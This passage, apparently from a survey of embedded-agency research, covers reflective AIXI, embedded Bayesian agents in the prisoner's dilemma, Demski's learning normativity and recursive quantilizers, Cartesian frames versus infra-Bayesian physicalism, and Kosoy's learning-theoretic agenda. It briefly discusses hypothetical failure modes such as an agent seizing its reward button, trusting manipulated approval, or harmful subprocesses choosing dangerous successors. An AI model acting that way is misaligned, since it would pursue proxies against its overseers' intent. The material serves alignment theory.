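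Meulemans and colleagues attribute joint AIXI's problems to its hypothesis class. Joint AIXI predicts its own actions using hypotheses that can't include the agent producing them, so it has no grain of truth. Wyeth and Hutter largely agree, writing that reflective AIXI "neatly resolves" the problems described in their own paper.

### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues combine joint prediction with an oracle. They call a hypothesis a *universe* if it generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. An *embedded Bayesian agent* assigns probabilities to universes and updates them on everything it does and sees. Like joint AIXI, it treats its own actions as evidence.

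Two constructions provide a grain of truth. One adapts reflective oracles, and the other is a new *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor whose hypotheses can query the predictor itself. The inductor leaves the probability of never producing an answer unassigned, whereas a reflective oracle distributes it arbitrarily. The limitations are that all agents must share the same prior and that each can make only a limited number of queries per action, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future.

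The agents differ most from AIXI when they may be dealing with others like themselves. In the main example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

The agents don't know that they are identical. Each gives a prior probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise expects an unrelated policy drawn from some prior. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy from this prior defects in the first $k$ rounds when the other player does too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

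$$c_k=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

If the other player is a copy, cooperating yields a payoff of 2 and defecting yields 1. If it is unrelated, defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating. When the agent assigns probability $c_k$ to the other player being a copy, the expected advantage of cooperating is $c_k-(1-c_k)=2c_k-1$, so the agent cooperates once $c_k$ exceeds 1/2.

For example, let $\alpha$ be 10%. Suppose 5% of the policies in the prior always defect, and half of the rest drop out of the defecting group each round.

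| Rounds of mutual defection so far | $m_k$ | Probability of a copy | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 17% | −0.65 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 28% | −0.44 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 40% | −0.21 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 50.4% | +0.01 |

Both agents defect four times and then cooperate forever. If $\alpha$ were below about 4.8%, they would never start cooperating, because an opponent that always defects would remain the better explanation. If an agent with the 10% prior faced an opponent that always defects, it would cooperate once, see that the other player was not a copy, and go back to defecting.

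The prior therefore determines the outcome. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large $\alpha$ because two identical agents are simpler to describe, taking roughly half as many bits as two different agents of similar complexity. They prove that a simplicity prior always links an agent's policy to its environment to some extent, and that the link is arbitrarily strong for some pairs of policy and environment.

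### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is never one. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives:

- In a **subjective embedded equilibrium**, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including what its actions reveal about the others. Nothing that happens in play contradicts those beliefs.
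- In an **embedded equilibrium**, the agents agree on how their policies are related and use this shared knowledge to predict what would follow from an action that none of them takes.

In repeated games, embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth get arbitrarily close to the first kind, provided they never completely rule out any action. If they also have the same beliefs, their play approaches the second kind.

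An agent that is certain to cooperate has no defined belief about what happens if it defects, which is the $0/0$ problem from 2018. Meulemans and colleagues define this belief as a limit. Suppose both players defect with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise both cooperate. However small $\varepsilon$ is, an agent that defects should expect the other to defect too, for a payoff of 1 instead of 2, so cooperation is best. But if $\varepsilon$ is the probability that only this agent defects, defecting gives a payoff of 3. In both cases, the probability that both players cooperate approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0. The limit gives the agent a defined belief about defecting, but that belief depends on an assumption about how the agents are related.

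The reasoning is also evidential. Causal decision theorists would defect, for the same reason they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it allows cooperation and partly because it suits models that predict sequences, including today's language-based AI agents.

In more general environments, where agents must also learn their rewards, a dualistic agent can reach the same cooperative outcome if it has the hypothesis that its environment copies its action. That hypothesis gets the causes wrong, and a large prior weight for it is harder to justify. The concept of subjective embedded equilibrium also becomes too permissive in these environments. Any set of deterministic policies is such an equilibrium under some beliefs, because an agent may be convinced that any deviation would be catastrophic and so never test that belief.

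### What these agents still lack

Wyeth and Hutter regard unlimited computation as the most serious limitation of reflective AIXI. The reflective universal inductor doesn't remove this limitation, because it restricts how many questions an agent may ask its oracle but not the computation needed to answer them. An embedded agent that is smaller than its world has neither kind of oracle.

Damage to the agent is another problem, because AIXI assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy. A self-predicting agent can at least represent this danger, since it can consider a universe in which a rock hits the robot and the robot's actions are nonsensical afterwards. But Meulemans and colleagues' ideal planner ignores its self-model when it chooses. It evaluates each policy as though it will follow that policy forever, so it can foresee the rock and still expect to act normally afterwards.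 It would even treat those normal actions as evidence that the rock had done no harm. Versions that plan a limited number of steps, however, use the self-model to predict their actions after those steps, so they can account for damage beyond their planning horizon.

The ideal planner's assumption that it will make its later choices itself also causes trouble with self-modification, because an agent that rewrites its code hands those choices to a different program. The limited planners predict that they will keep improving through learning, but this prediction isn't a theory of which changes to make to their code. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement. That agent has unlimited computation, so it has no use for a faster version of itself.

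In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical model, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment. The environment can alter or erase the agent like any other bits on the tape. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

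## Learning normativity: values without a trusted source of feedback

The self-predicting variants of AIXI still maximise a reward that arrives with their observations, and their designers treat that reward as correct by definition. An embedded agent gets its reward from a physical device or from people, and both can be wrong. More data of the same kind won't help, because a wrong hypothesis about what is valuable can predict that data well. In the 2018 example of AIXI's reward button, the hypothesis that reward comes from the button predicts the reward better than the hypothesis that it reflects what the programmers value. Similarly, the hypothesis that people value whatever they say they value predicts their answers well, even if someone has manipulated them.

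In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski asks how an agent could learn what it should do without a *gold standard*, a measure that researchers trust enough to treat as the truth. He uses *normativity* to mean correct behaviour, or roughly what people mean by "should".

### Language as a model

A child learning English hears and reads many mistakes, and has to distinguish them from correct usage. Native speakers can't state all the rules of their language, and the rules they can state have exceptions. They recognise correct usage more reliably than they produce it, so they can often correct their own sentences. Nearly everyone learns the language, even though no text, rule or speaker is a final authority on it.

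A learner can also surpass its teachers. A program that only imitates human writing should make human mistakes. But if a program spelled perfectly and argued more clearly than the texts it learned from, readers could tell that it wrote better than people do, by standards people often fail to meet.

Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, accepts that language is a skill with no gold standard but objects that it has no single norm either, since journalists and novelists, for example, treat facts differently. He thinks a superhuman writer would be better than people at many tasks with different norms, rather than closer to one ideal form of English.

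### Feedback that may be wrong

Demski wants an agent that can learn even though any label, demonstration or rule may be mistaken. Teachers should therefore be able to express uncertainty, and two existing methods allow this. In a *Jeffrey update*, the teacher sets the new probability, such as a 90% chance that a picture shows a cat. With *virtual evidence*, the teacher gives only the strength of the evidence, such as nine to one in favour of a cat. An agent that was 99% sure the picture showed a dog would raise its probability of a cat to 90% after the Jeffrey update, but only to about 8% after the virtual evidence.

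Neither method lets the agent reinterpret past feedback. The comment "weird" may mean unusual or bad, and a teacher's labels may be less reliable just before lunch. If an agent decides that the distinction between fruit and vegetables isn't useful, it should still be able to learn something from old labels that relied on it.

A later correction can change how an agent interprets an earlier label, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a reviewer labels plans as good or bad, and half of all plans are good. The agent gives a 90% probability to the hypothesis that the reviewer is right nine times in ten throughout the day, and 10% to the hypothesis that labels from just before lunch are no better than coin tosses.

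1. At 11:50 the reviewer labels a plan bad. The chance that the plan is good is 10% under the first hypothesis and 50% under the second. The weighted average is 14%.
2. After lunch, the reviewer checks three other labels from just before lunch and finds all three wrong. Each error is five times as likely under the second hypothesis, so the odds in its favour rise by a factor of 125, from 1 to 9 to about 14 to 1.
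3. The agent now gives the second hypothesis a 93% probability. The chance that the 11:50 plan is good rises to 47%, although nobody has looked at that plan again.

Demski points out that learning without a gold standard is no special problem for a Bayesian with the right prior. But in this example, someone chose the two hypotheses and assumed the afternoon checks were accurate, and those choices may also be wrong.

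### No fixed top level

Designers who can't write down what they value can have the agent learn it, but they must then specify how it learns. If the agent learns that too, they must specify how it learns to learn. Demski thinks each added level of learning helps, because people can say something useful at each level, but it also requires a new specification, which the designers could get wrong.

He therefore wants an agent that learns at every level, so that the designers don't have to supply a perfect standard at any of them. People can give feedback on only a few levels, so the agent has to apply what it learns at one level to the others. For instance, a preference for simple hypotheses is useful at almost every level.

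Teachers should also be able to criticise the agent's reasoning, since its methods can be wrong even when none of its answers looks wrong. Such criticism matters for subsystem alignment, because a hypothesis that predicts well may contain a process with goals of its own.

In Bayesian terms, criticism of reasoning is feedback about hypotheses, and the standard way of handling it generalises badly. Suppose an agent has four equally likely hypotheses, and two of them, $A_1$ and $A_2$, share a suspect component. The teacher rejects $A_1$. The remaining probabilities must add up to one, so each of the other three rises from 25% to 33%. The agent now believes $A_2$ more than before, although the teacher's objection applies to it too.

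A second layer of hypotheses could learn which first-layer hypotheses are suspect, but then nobody could correct the second layer. Demski requires that feedback reach every part of the system that can change. Each hypothesis would then have to include a way of judging hypotheses, including itself. According to his *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), it is unclear how to update beliefs about such hypotheses. An observation that discredits one hypothesis should also affect the hypotheses that it rated highly or poorly, which seems to violate Bayes' rule. The known guarantees for Bayesian learners don't help, because they cover predictions of observations, not feedback about hypotheses.

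### Quantilizers

To show that his criteria might be met together, Demski starts from the *quantilizer*, an agent that optimizes only mildly. It needs a value function $V$, a fraction $q$, and a "safe" distribution $S$ over possible outputs, such as a model of what people usually do. It ranks the outputs by $V$ and picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of $S$.

If an output drawn from $S$ has probability $c$ of being catastrophic, then

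$$\Pr(\text{catastrophe})\le\frac{c}{q}$$

In the worst case, all the catastrophic outputs are in the top fraction, where selection makes each of them $1/q$ times as likely. If $c$ is one in 10,000 and the quantilizer picks from the top 1%, the risk is at most 1%. The bound holds however wrong $V$ is, as long as the chance that $S$ produces a catastrophic output is at most $c$.

Someone still has to supply $V$, $S$ and $q$. In a *recursive quantilizer*, other quantilizers choose them. The first version works with packages, each containing an output for the user, a value function, a safe distribution and a fraction. The operation $Q$ takes the value function from one package, the safe distribution from a second and the fraction from a third, and selects a new package. Demski looks for a distribution $D$ over packages that this operation leaves unchanged:

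$$x_1,x_2,x_3\sim D\ \text{independently}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q(x_1,x_2,x_3)\sim D$$

Another round of quantilizing would then make no difference, so $D$ replaces an infinite series of levels. But many distributions satisfy this condition, including useless ones. For example, a package whose safe distribution contains only itself will reproduce itself forever. Demski therefore keeps a range of possible starting distributions and uses feedback to favour those that lead to good results. His only method for this was to run a large tree of quantilizers many times.

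His own assessment of this version was mixed:

| Criterion | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Any feedback may be wrong | Not addressed directly |
| Teachers can express uncertainty | Missing, but easy to add |
| The agent can reinterpret feedback | Failed |
| No perfect value function at any level | Very largely met |
| Learning at every level | Very largely met |
| Lessons carry over between levels | Largely met |
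| Feedback on reasoning | Largely met |
| Feedback on the whole process | Partly met |
| The agent generalises from feedback on reasoning | Largely met |

The two main weaknesses have different causes. The agent couldn't reinterpret feedback because the way feedback was translated into an update was permanently fixed. Feedback didn't reach the whole process because a harmful package in the starting distribution could disappear after selecting successors that looked innocent but were dangerous. Feedback against the original package would then come too late.

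### The second construction

A few weeks later, Demski published a revised design in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020). It replaces the packages with question-answering systems, which can be asked for a value function, a safe distribution or an answer to the user's question. It works as follows:

1. People supply a safe distribution over such systems and a simple value function that reads all their feedback literally. A quantilizer uses these to select a first generation.
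2. One system from that generation supplies a new value function and another supplies a new safe distribution. A quantilizer uses these to select the next generation.
3. The process repeats until further rounds make no difference. Each new value function has access to the complete record of feedback.

In the lunch example, the system in the first round would take the 11:50 label at face value. Systems in later rounds could detect the reviewer's errors and discount the label. Literal feedback always shapes the first round, so the agent can't ignore people entirely, but later systems may interpret what people said quite differently.

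A practical version would replace each generation with a learned approximation that takes less computation. This resembles Christiano's *iterated amplification*, in which a person repeatedly answers questions with the help of AI systems that learn from the results. Christiano's design leaves a human in charge of the reasoning at each stage, while Demski's lets the systems improve on human methods of reasoning, provided the improvements follow from what people have taught them.

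Demski soon doubted that quantilizers were the right starting point, because the bound on risk gets worse with repetition. Suppose the original distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and each round keeps the best 10% as the next round's safe distribution. The bound grows tenfold each round, so after six rounds it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. If each round instead halved the previous round's risk, starting from 1%, the total risk would stay below 2%. Demski suggests a requirement of this kind, but he has no argument that better value functions would reduce the risk fast enough.

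He also expects good systems to be very rare. If one random system in a billion fits the feedback well enough, the quantilizer must pick from roughly the best billionth. The bound is then useful only if catastrophic systems are much rarer than one in a billion. Catastrophic systems are probably more common than that, because many other sets of values are just as coherent. Searching only near a system that is already good would help, but even a small modification could lead a system to prefer successors with the opposite values.

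### Must something be held fixed?

One objection is that learning has to start from something. If every standard is open to revision, it is unclear what makes one revision better than another. Demski suggests ways of ending this regress, but Jérémy finds none of them satisfying. A system that judges itself depends heavily on its initial beliefs, and two such systems may reach different conclusions. He doesn't consider this fatal, because the agenda's purpose is to set out open problems.

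Olson, who works on machine ethics at Northwestern University, gives a different argument for fixed points. A system that learns norms purely from evidence behaves ethically only if it is lucky in what it observes, so Olson proposes building in basic moral norms as guard rails.

Demski concedes that "We can't avoid all assumptions", but argues that a value function assumes far more than its designers intend. They mean it as a rough guide to good outcomes, but the agent treats it as an exact definition of what is good. He compares his aim to a programmable computer, whose fixed hardware can run almost any program. The learning system could likewise be fixed and still revise any particular way of judging hypotheses.

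The second construction keeps several things fixed, including the quantilizing rule, the record of feedback and the literal first reading. None of these finally settles what is good, so the construction answers the claim that some *value judgment* must be beyond correction. It still needs a good start, because a bad enough first generation will select bad successors, and nothing in the procedure guarantees a recovery.

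A commenter on the second construction restated the objection as a dilemma. If the order of feedback matters, early mistakes may distort how the agent interprets the rest, but if it doesn't, the agent can't get better at interpreting feedback over time. Demski answered that the system could restart from scratch whenever it received new feedback. The first generation would treat all the feedback equally, and each later generation would reinterpret all of it with a better interpreter. The commenter still thought early feedback might lock in a bad interpretation, and they did not resolve the disagreement. Demski admits that constant restarts would be impractical. Without them, a partly trained system might become so confident in its own interpretation that it ignored further feedback.

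The same commenter doubted that people could give useful feedback at high levels. Demski replied that much of this feedback, such as advice on how to reason with probabilities, would apply to every level at once. They disagreed more deeply about whether safety requires the agenda's goal. The commenter thought a simple method of interpreting feedback could work for systems well beyond human ability, and that people could then use those systems to design a better method. Demski expects any fixed method to fail once the system interpreting the feedback is capable enough.

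### Work since 2020

Demski published both constructions without a working implementation or a proof that either settles on a safe distribution. The later posts in his ten-post collection *Pointing at Normativity* turn from quantilizers to logical induction. A logical inductor sets its probabilities like prices in a market, where betting strategies called *traders* gain influence by making good bets.

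In *complete feedback* (2024), Demski proposes that the people training such a system should be able to add any trader. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives feedback only on rewards and observations, which can never rule out the hypothesis that whatever the user will reward is good. A trainer who can add traders could bet directly against that hypothesis. The system would also have to learn which feedback is *legitimate*, so that it doesn't trust approval it could get through manipulation. Demski calls complete feedback necessary for safety in some sense, but not sufficient, because the trainer still has to recognise harmful hypotheses.

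One commenter asked for the mathematics, and Demski agreed that the idea needed a better write-up. Another warned against editing beliefs that a learning process keeps pushing towards accuracy, because the process may bypass the edit.

The last post in the collection treats evidence and predictions as the same kind of thing. In a logical inductor, a proof settles a bet completely, as if a trader with unlimited money had bought one side. A human judgment could move the price like a trader with less money, and could turn out to be wrong. This would give fallible feedback a natural place in the theory. A commenter objected that no proofs exist to settle bets on philosophical questions, so people who start with different intuitions might never agree.

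Olson and Forbus (2024) have begun to formalize the narrower problem of how an agent learns another's moral beliefs from testimony. They give axioms that any theory of this learning must satisfy, and argue for representing uncertainty about norms with *belief functions* instead of ordinary probabilities.

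## Is the line between agent and environment chosen, computed or discovered?

Four of the programmes described so far treat the line between an agent and its environment differently. In Cartesian frames, whoever describes the situation chooses where to draw the line. Infra-Bayesian physicalism replaces the line with a calculation of which programs the physical world runs. Critch and others who study boundaries hope to find it in the flow of information, and Flint's account of optimization does without it. Some of these differences come from the programmes' different aims, but others are disagreements that a proof could settle.

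### One program on two computers

An invented example illustrates the differences. Two computers, one upstairs and one downstairs, run the same program on the same input. In the morning, the program decides whether to keep the downstairs computer on or turn it off, but only the upstairs computer is wired to the power switch. In the afternoon, each computer that is still on lights its lamp red or green, as the program decides. $RG$ denotes the world in which the upstairs lamp is red and the downstairs lamp is green, and $R-$ denotes the world in which the upstairs lamp is red and the downstairs computer is off.

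| Approach | The agent | What it controls | If the downstairs computer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian frames | Either computer, or the program, as the modeller prefers | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | The program, wherever it runs | Both lamps and the switch | The agent continues without a backup |
| Boundaries | Each computer, or the pair | Whatever its outputs affect | One region stops making decisions |
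| Agent-free optimization | None needed | No separate controller | The system becomes less robust or leaves its basin |

**Cartesian frames.** Here are two of the possible frames:

$$\begin{array}{c|cc}\text{Upstairs computer}&\text{downstairs picks red}&\text{downstairs picks green}\\ \hline \text{keep, red}&RR&RG\\ \text{keep, green}&GR&GG\\ \text{stop, red}&R-&R-\\ \text{stop, green}&G-&G-\end{array}\qquad\begin{array}{c|c}\text{Program}&\ast\\ \hline \text{keep, red}&RR\\ \text{keep, green}&GG\\ \text{stop, red}&R-\\ \text{stop, green}&G-\end{array}$$

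The upstairs computer controls its own lamp and whether the downstairs computer stays on, but not the colour of the downstairs lamp. The program controls that colour too. Swapping the rows and columns of the left-hand frame makes the downstairs computer the agent. It controls nothing, because both of its rows contain $R-$ and $G-$, so the power cut has the same effect as the meteor in the umbrella example. For the program, stopping the downstairs computer is a commitment that leaves the program with two of its four options.

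**Infra-Bayesian physicalism.** Both lamps display the output of one program, so $RG$ can't happen while both computers work correctly. If we suppose that the program picks red, both lamps change at once, as in the right-hand frame. The downstairs computer matters only as a backup. Suppose each computer that is on has an independent 10% chance of crashing over lunch, which leaves its lamp dark.

1. With both computers on, the only outcome that is possible whichever colour the program picks is two dark lamps, which has a probability of 1%.
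2. By a result in Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), the probability that the universe doesn't run the afternoon decision is therefore at most 1%.
3. With the downstairs computer off, the remaining lamp is dark 10% of the time, so the limit rises to 10%.

If the computers never crashed, the limit would be zero in both cases, and the agent would lose nothing.

The answer changes if the computers receive different inputs, because the program then has two experiences. In the 2021 formula for selfish agents, only the copy with the lowest loss counts. Suppose the upstairs copy would have a lifetime loss of 8 and the downstairs copy a loss of 2. If a life cut short counts as a loss of 8 or more, stopping the downstairs copy raises the agent's total loss from 2 to at least 8. If the two losses were swapped, stopping the downstairs copy would leave the total at 2.

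Physicalism also covers a downstairs computer that runs a rewritten version of the program. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding a program to the agent's list makes no difference if its output follows from the outputs of programs already listed. So the rewritten version counts as another copy if the agent's hypothesis implies that the two versions always agree, and as a separate program if the hypothesis leaves this open.

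**Boundaries.** Suppose the program decides to stop the downstairs computer on 10% of mornings, and the wire acts directly on the downstairs computer's memory. If the computers have unrelated inputs, the downstairs memory gives no information about the upstairs decision, so infiltration at that step is 0.469 bits, the full uncertainty about whether the power will go off. If the inputs are the same, the downstairs memory already determines the upstairs decision. The upstairs computer then adds no information, so infiltration is zero even though the upstairs computer can still cut the power. An experimenter could reveal the connection by changing the upstairs decision and leaving the downstairs memory alone.

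Infiltration is therefore low for each computer and for the pair, so it can't be used to tell which of these is the agent. It stays at zero after the power cut, because a blank memory is perfectly predictable. It is also debatable whether the power cut violates the downstairs computer's boundary in Critch's sense, since the downstairs program had reached the same decision.

Someone must also decide whether the power socket is part of the computer. If the socket is part of the passive boundary, and the signal reaches the socket one step before it reaches the memory, infiltration is zero even with unrelated inputs. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* leaves the corresponding question about people open. A footnote says that a person's environment is roughly the rest of the universe and that it isn't clear how to specify it in advance.

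**Agent-free optimization.** Flint's definition requires a target. Suppose the program always picks green and relights its lamp if someone puts it out. If the target is at least one green lamp, the system can still meet it after either computer stops, but not if the other then stops too. If the target is two green lamps, stopping one computer takes the system out of its basin.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint also rates systems by *duality*, or how far one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. Here the computers act on the lamps, but neither computer is needed to get one green lamp.

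Flint notes that every system eventually runs down, and suggests either assuming an external power source or considering only a limited period. Assuming a power source would exclude the power cut, which is the event that matters in this case, so only the time limit is suitable.

### Are frames more general than boundaries?

In Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), a boundary divides a world's *objects* into an inside and an outside, whereas a frame factors the set of the world's possible *states*. Every boundary gives a frame, because the states of the inside and the states of the outside are two factors, but some frames don't come from any boundary. Suppose there are two lamps, one upstairs and one downstairs, and each can be either of two colours. The only way to divide the lamps is to put one on each side. But their four possible states also factor into the colour of the upstairs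 lamp and whether the lamps match, and no group of lamps corresponds to "whether they match".

Garrabrant adds that the world rarely comes divided into objects, and that any division we are given could be wrong, so someone who starts with a list of objects may already have assumed part of the answer. He admits that this argument is weaker than it sounds, because factoring states into objects and sorting objects into groups are different kinds of operation.

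Garrabrant's main practical reason is that he expects what he calls informational organisms, such as genes, memes and algorithms, to become more powerful relative to physical ones, so frames that pick them out will be more useful for prediction. The program on two computers is an informational organism and has no location of its own. Neither does an organism that something else is predicting. He also thinks people may need several frames at once, with no single factorization that refines them all. He called this a major change of mind, because much of his work on finite factored sets had been a search for the one true factorization.

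The post also allows for "thick" boundaries, which belong to both the inside and the outside and work much like Markov blankets. Garrabrant suggests that an agent's boundary might include the history of its development. In the two-computer case, this history would include the program's installation, which explains why the lamps agree.

Critch largely accepted the distinction but wanted to keep the word "boundary" for both ideas. Social boundaries, for example, are hard to describe in terms of particles, but he thinks they are often Markov blankets in a more abstract space. Garrabrant agreed. Allowing abstract spaces makes boundaries nearly as general as frames, but someone must then choose the space.

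Another participant in the discussion questioned whether generality was the right aim. Frames provide a language for studying agents, whereas Critch wants a condition that something must meet to be an agent. A general language should be able to describe a gas in thermal equilibrium, which a theory meant to identify agents should exclude. Garrabrant's argument doesn't resolve this objection, since a definition that fits everything can't distinguish real agents from other things.

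The reply doesn't refute Garrabrant either, because a test for agents needs candidates to apply it to. A search limited to physical regions could find either computer, or the pair, but not the program as distinct from the machines running it. A search over all factorizations could include the program, but would have far too many candidates to check. The two ideas could work together, with frames supplying candidates and a measure such as infiltration ranking them. The main obstacle is that finite factored sets can't yet represent which way information flows.

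### A free choice or a known program

Frames and physicalism are harder to combine, because each takes for granted something that the other tries to explain.

A frame assumes a set of possible worlds and a free choice, but not probabilities, goals or source code. Even so, writing the agent and the environment as sets is a substantial assumption. At a workshop described in Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), a small group listed the words and symbols Nathaniel Virgo had used in a talk on the good regulator theorem, including $h:E\times A\to E\times A$. Virgo had been thinking of $E$ and $A$ as sets, but the group had not committed to that, so they regarded even this formula as intuition.

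Physicalism begins with a finite list of programs and an agent that knows its own source code. The 2021 version also assumes fixed sets of actions and observations, and a rule for which histories are consistent with a correctly working computer. The agent's program still has inputs and outputs, so some of the old line between agent and environment remains.

Free choice also has a counterpart in physicalism, which is the agent's Knightian uncertainty about its own output. The two correspond closely in the example of the umbrella agent that sees the weather, whose frame has four rows, one for each policy. The physicalist version treats the policy as an unknown fact about the agent's code, and the weather and umbrella as the physical state. In the world $ur$, where it rains and the agent carries an umbrella, two policies are still possible: "always carry it" and "carry it exactly when it rains".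 These are the two rows of the frame that contain $ur$. Both policies give the same output for "rain" but different outputs for "sun", so the hypothesis implies that the universe runs the agent's code on the input "rain", but not necessarily on "sun".

Both theories can use the same table in this example. In general, a modeller can write a frame without knowing any code, so even the atmosphere can have one, but a physicalist agent can locate itself only by looking for its own code. Kosoy and Appel listed uncertainty about the source code as future work, though a later note suggests that handling this uncertainty may be unnecessary, since a program can be written to have access to its own text.

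More detail also has opposite effects in the two theories. In frames, a finer description of worlds can make events unobservable. In the 2021 version of physicalism, a finer description of the physical state never removes anything from the list of computations that must be running, and it may add to the list. Whatever the most detailed true description implies is therefore a natural candidate for an objective answer in physicalism. The case for that candidate is weaker in the 2025 version, where learning more can overturn an earlier conclusion.

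### Differences of purpose and real conflicts

Several of the disagreements are only differences of purpose. Someone who finds a real boundary can represent it as a frame and can also ask which targets the whole system tends towards. Flint's definition allows an optimizing system to contain agents. In the two-computer case, there is one agent under physicalism, while a search for boundaries might find two, but this is partly because agents are programs in physicalism and regions in the boundary search.

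Frames and physicalism conflict over whether there is a fact about which programs the universe runs. Kosoy and Appel hope that there is, while someone using frames can treat a program as one agent or two without being wrong. An example adapted from *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* shows why it remains open whether there is such a fact. A lamp displays a program's output, but an observer doesn't know whether red means 0 or 1.

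- If the observer keeps two hypotheses, one for each colour code, the program must be running under both.
- If the observer merges them with equal weight into one hypothesis whose physical state records only the colour, red and green can be equally likely whatever the output. The program then need not be running.

Kosoy and Appel's agents analyse each hypothesis separately, so they reach the first conclusion. But an observer with the same doubt could reach either conclusion, depending on whether the physical state includes the colour code.

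An agreement theorem could decide the question by showing that physicalist agents with different source code, given enough evidence about the same universe, come to agree on which programs are running. Kosoy and Appel list such theorems as an open problem. A proof would support the view that the line can be computed. If two well-informed agents could disagree permanently, the answer would depend on the description, as it does in frames.

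An agent might not be able to settle this question from experience alone. Kosoy and Appel argue that a highly intelligent dualistic agent gives physicalism a low prior probability, because describing physicalism in dualistic terms requires the agent's own long source code. The same holds for a physicalist agent considering dualism, so each would need a lot of data to learn the other's view.

The two theories also conflict over whether there is one correct set of variables. When a reader asked why physicalism needs physical states if the agent's loss ignores them, Kosoy answered that the correct ontology consists of the outputs of programs together with the physical facts about them. She thought the formalism might be able to do without the physical states, but not without the bridge transform. In a footnote to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant doubts that the world factors into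 any single "true" set of variables. He mentions the "agent simulates predictor" problem, in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what a predictor has predicted about it. The agent can then know the prediction before it chooses, even though the prediction depends on how it chooses.

Garrabrant didn't defend the claim there. A satisfactory solution using one fixed list of programs would count against his doubt, and a proof that any solution needs two incompatible factorizations would count against Kosoy's position.

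## Does embedded agency reduce to learning theory?

Kosoy also argues more broadly that being embedded is enough to put an agent in a non-realizable situation. The universe is larger than any agent inside it, so no agent can hold a complete description of it. If she is right, much of embedded agency belongs to learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves how well a learner can do and how much data it needs.

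The claim covers some problems that don't look like learning. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can't predict something in its environment that predicts the agent, because an agent that knew the prediction could do the opposite. Newcomb's problem is then a special case of non-realizability. So is self-improvement, because an agent has to reason about itself without a perfect model of itself.

### The agenda as a method

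In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) starts from AIXI, which is guaranteed to be optimal only on average over the worlds it considers. Kosoy also wants a *frequentist guarantee*, a proof that the learner approaches the best possible behaviour in every world of some class. This guarantee usually takes the form of a regret bound.

Such a guarantee makes it possible to define learning. By Kosoy's definition, an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact, so the guarantee specifies which facts the agent can learn and how quickly. An average over many worlds is also a poor guide to the one universe we observe, which, for a realistic agent, isn't one of those worlds.

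Kosoy also sees a hint from evolution that human intelligence has some general guarantee. People evolved under selection for tasks like gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. A critic of an earlier version of this argument thought intelligence was more likely a large collection of innovations, each helping a little with a fairly broad range of tasks. The critic compared intelligence to the human body, which can handle all sorts of objects without having a simple core. Kosoy replied that the body does have a simple core, made up of a spine, jointed limbs and fingers, and that the rest mostly adds efficiency.

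In a discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy went further and claimed that for any reasonable reinforcement learner, there is some natural prior under which its average regret vanishes in the limit. She thinks this is also true of today's deep learning systems, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior.

However, Kosoy treats only part of embeddedness as non-realizability. In her 2023 list of problems, non-realizability is one of several obstacles to learning guarantees. She separately lists the privileged position AIXI gives its own observations, goals about things the agent never observes, and the question of which systems are agents. It therefore helps to separate the narrow claim that embeddedness is a kind of non-realizability from the broad claim that a good theory of embedded agents must prove learning guarantees.

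### Self-prediction with an oracle

Reflective oracles are a counterexample to the narrow claim. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI "faces a realizable learning problem", because its hypotheses include worlds that contain agents like it. Such an agent can have a true hypothesis about a world that includes it, but it still has other problems of embeddedness, such as damage and self-modification. Non-realizability can also occur without embeddedness. In the earlier fair-coin example, a forecaster who considers only two biased coins has no true hypothesis, even though the forecaster isn't part of the coin.

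Kosoy objects that all the agents must share the same oracle. A stronger objection is that reflective AIXI needs unlimited computing power. A program can approximate it, but an agent with a deadline can't know how far its current answers are from the final ones. The narrow claim is therefore false as a definition but still plausible for agents with limited computing power.

### Traps

A *trap* is a change that permanently limits what an agent can achieve. Traps are a problem for the broad claim because regret bounds usually assume a learner can recover from its mistakes.

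Kosoy's example has two possible worlds. In world 1, action A leads to a reward of −1 at every step forever, and action B leads to a reward of +1 at every step forever. In world 2, the two actions are swapped. The agent doesn't know which world it is in and can't find out without acting. If it chooses A with probability $p$, its expected regret after $T$ steps is $2pT$ in world 1 and $2(1-p)T$ in world 2. These add up to $2T$, so every algorithm has an average expected regret of at least 1 per step in at least one of the worlds, however long it runs.

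Other agents make traps more common because they remember what an agent has done to them. Traps also make planning harder. Even with a few simple hypotheses, finding the plan that is best on average is NP-hard when some changes are irreversible.

Ruling out traps isn't enough to give a useful regret bound. In the earlier password example, a wrong guess does no lasting harm, but each extra bit doubles the number of attempts the agent needs, so regret can grow exponentially with the amount there is to learn. Kosoy suggests treating the password as random noise, so that the bound measures how well the agent learns the structured part of the world.

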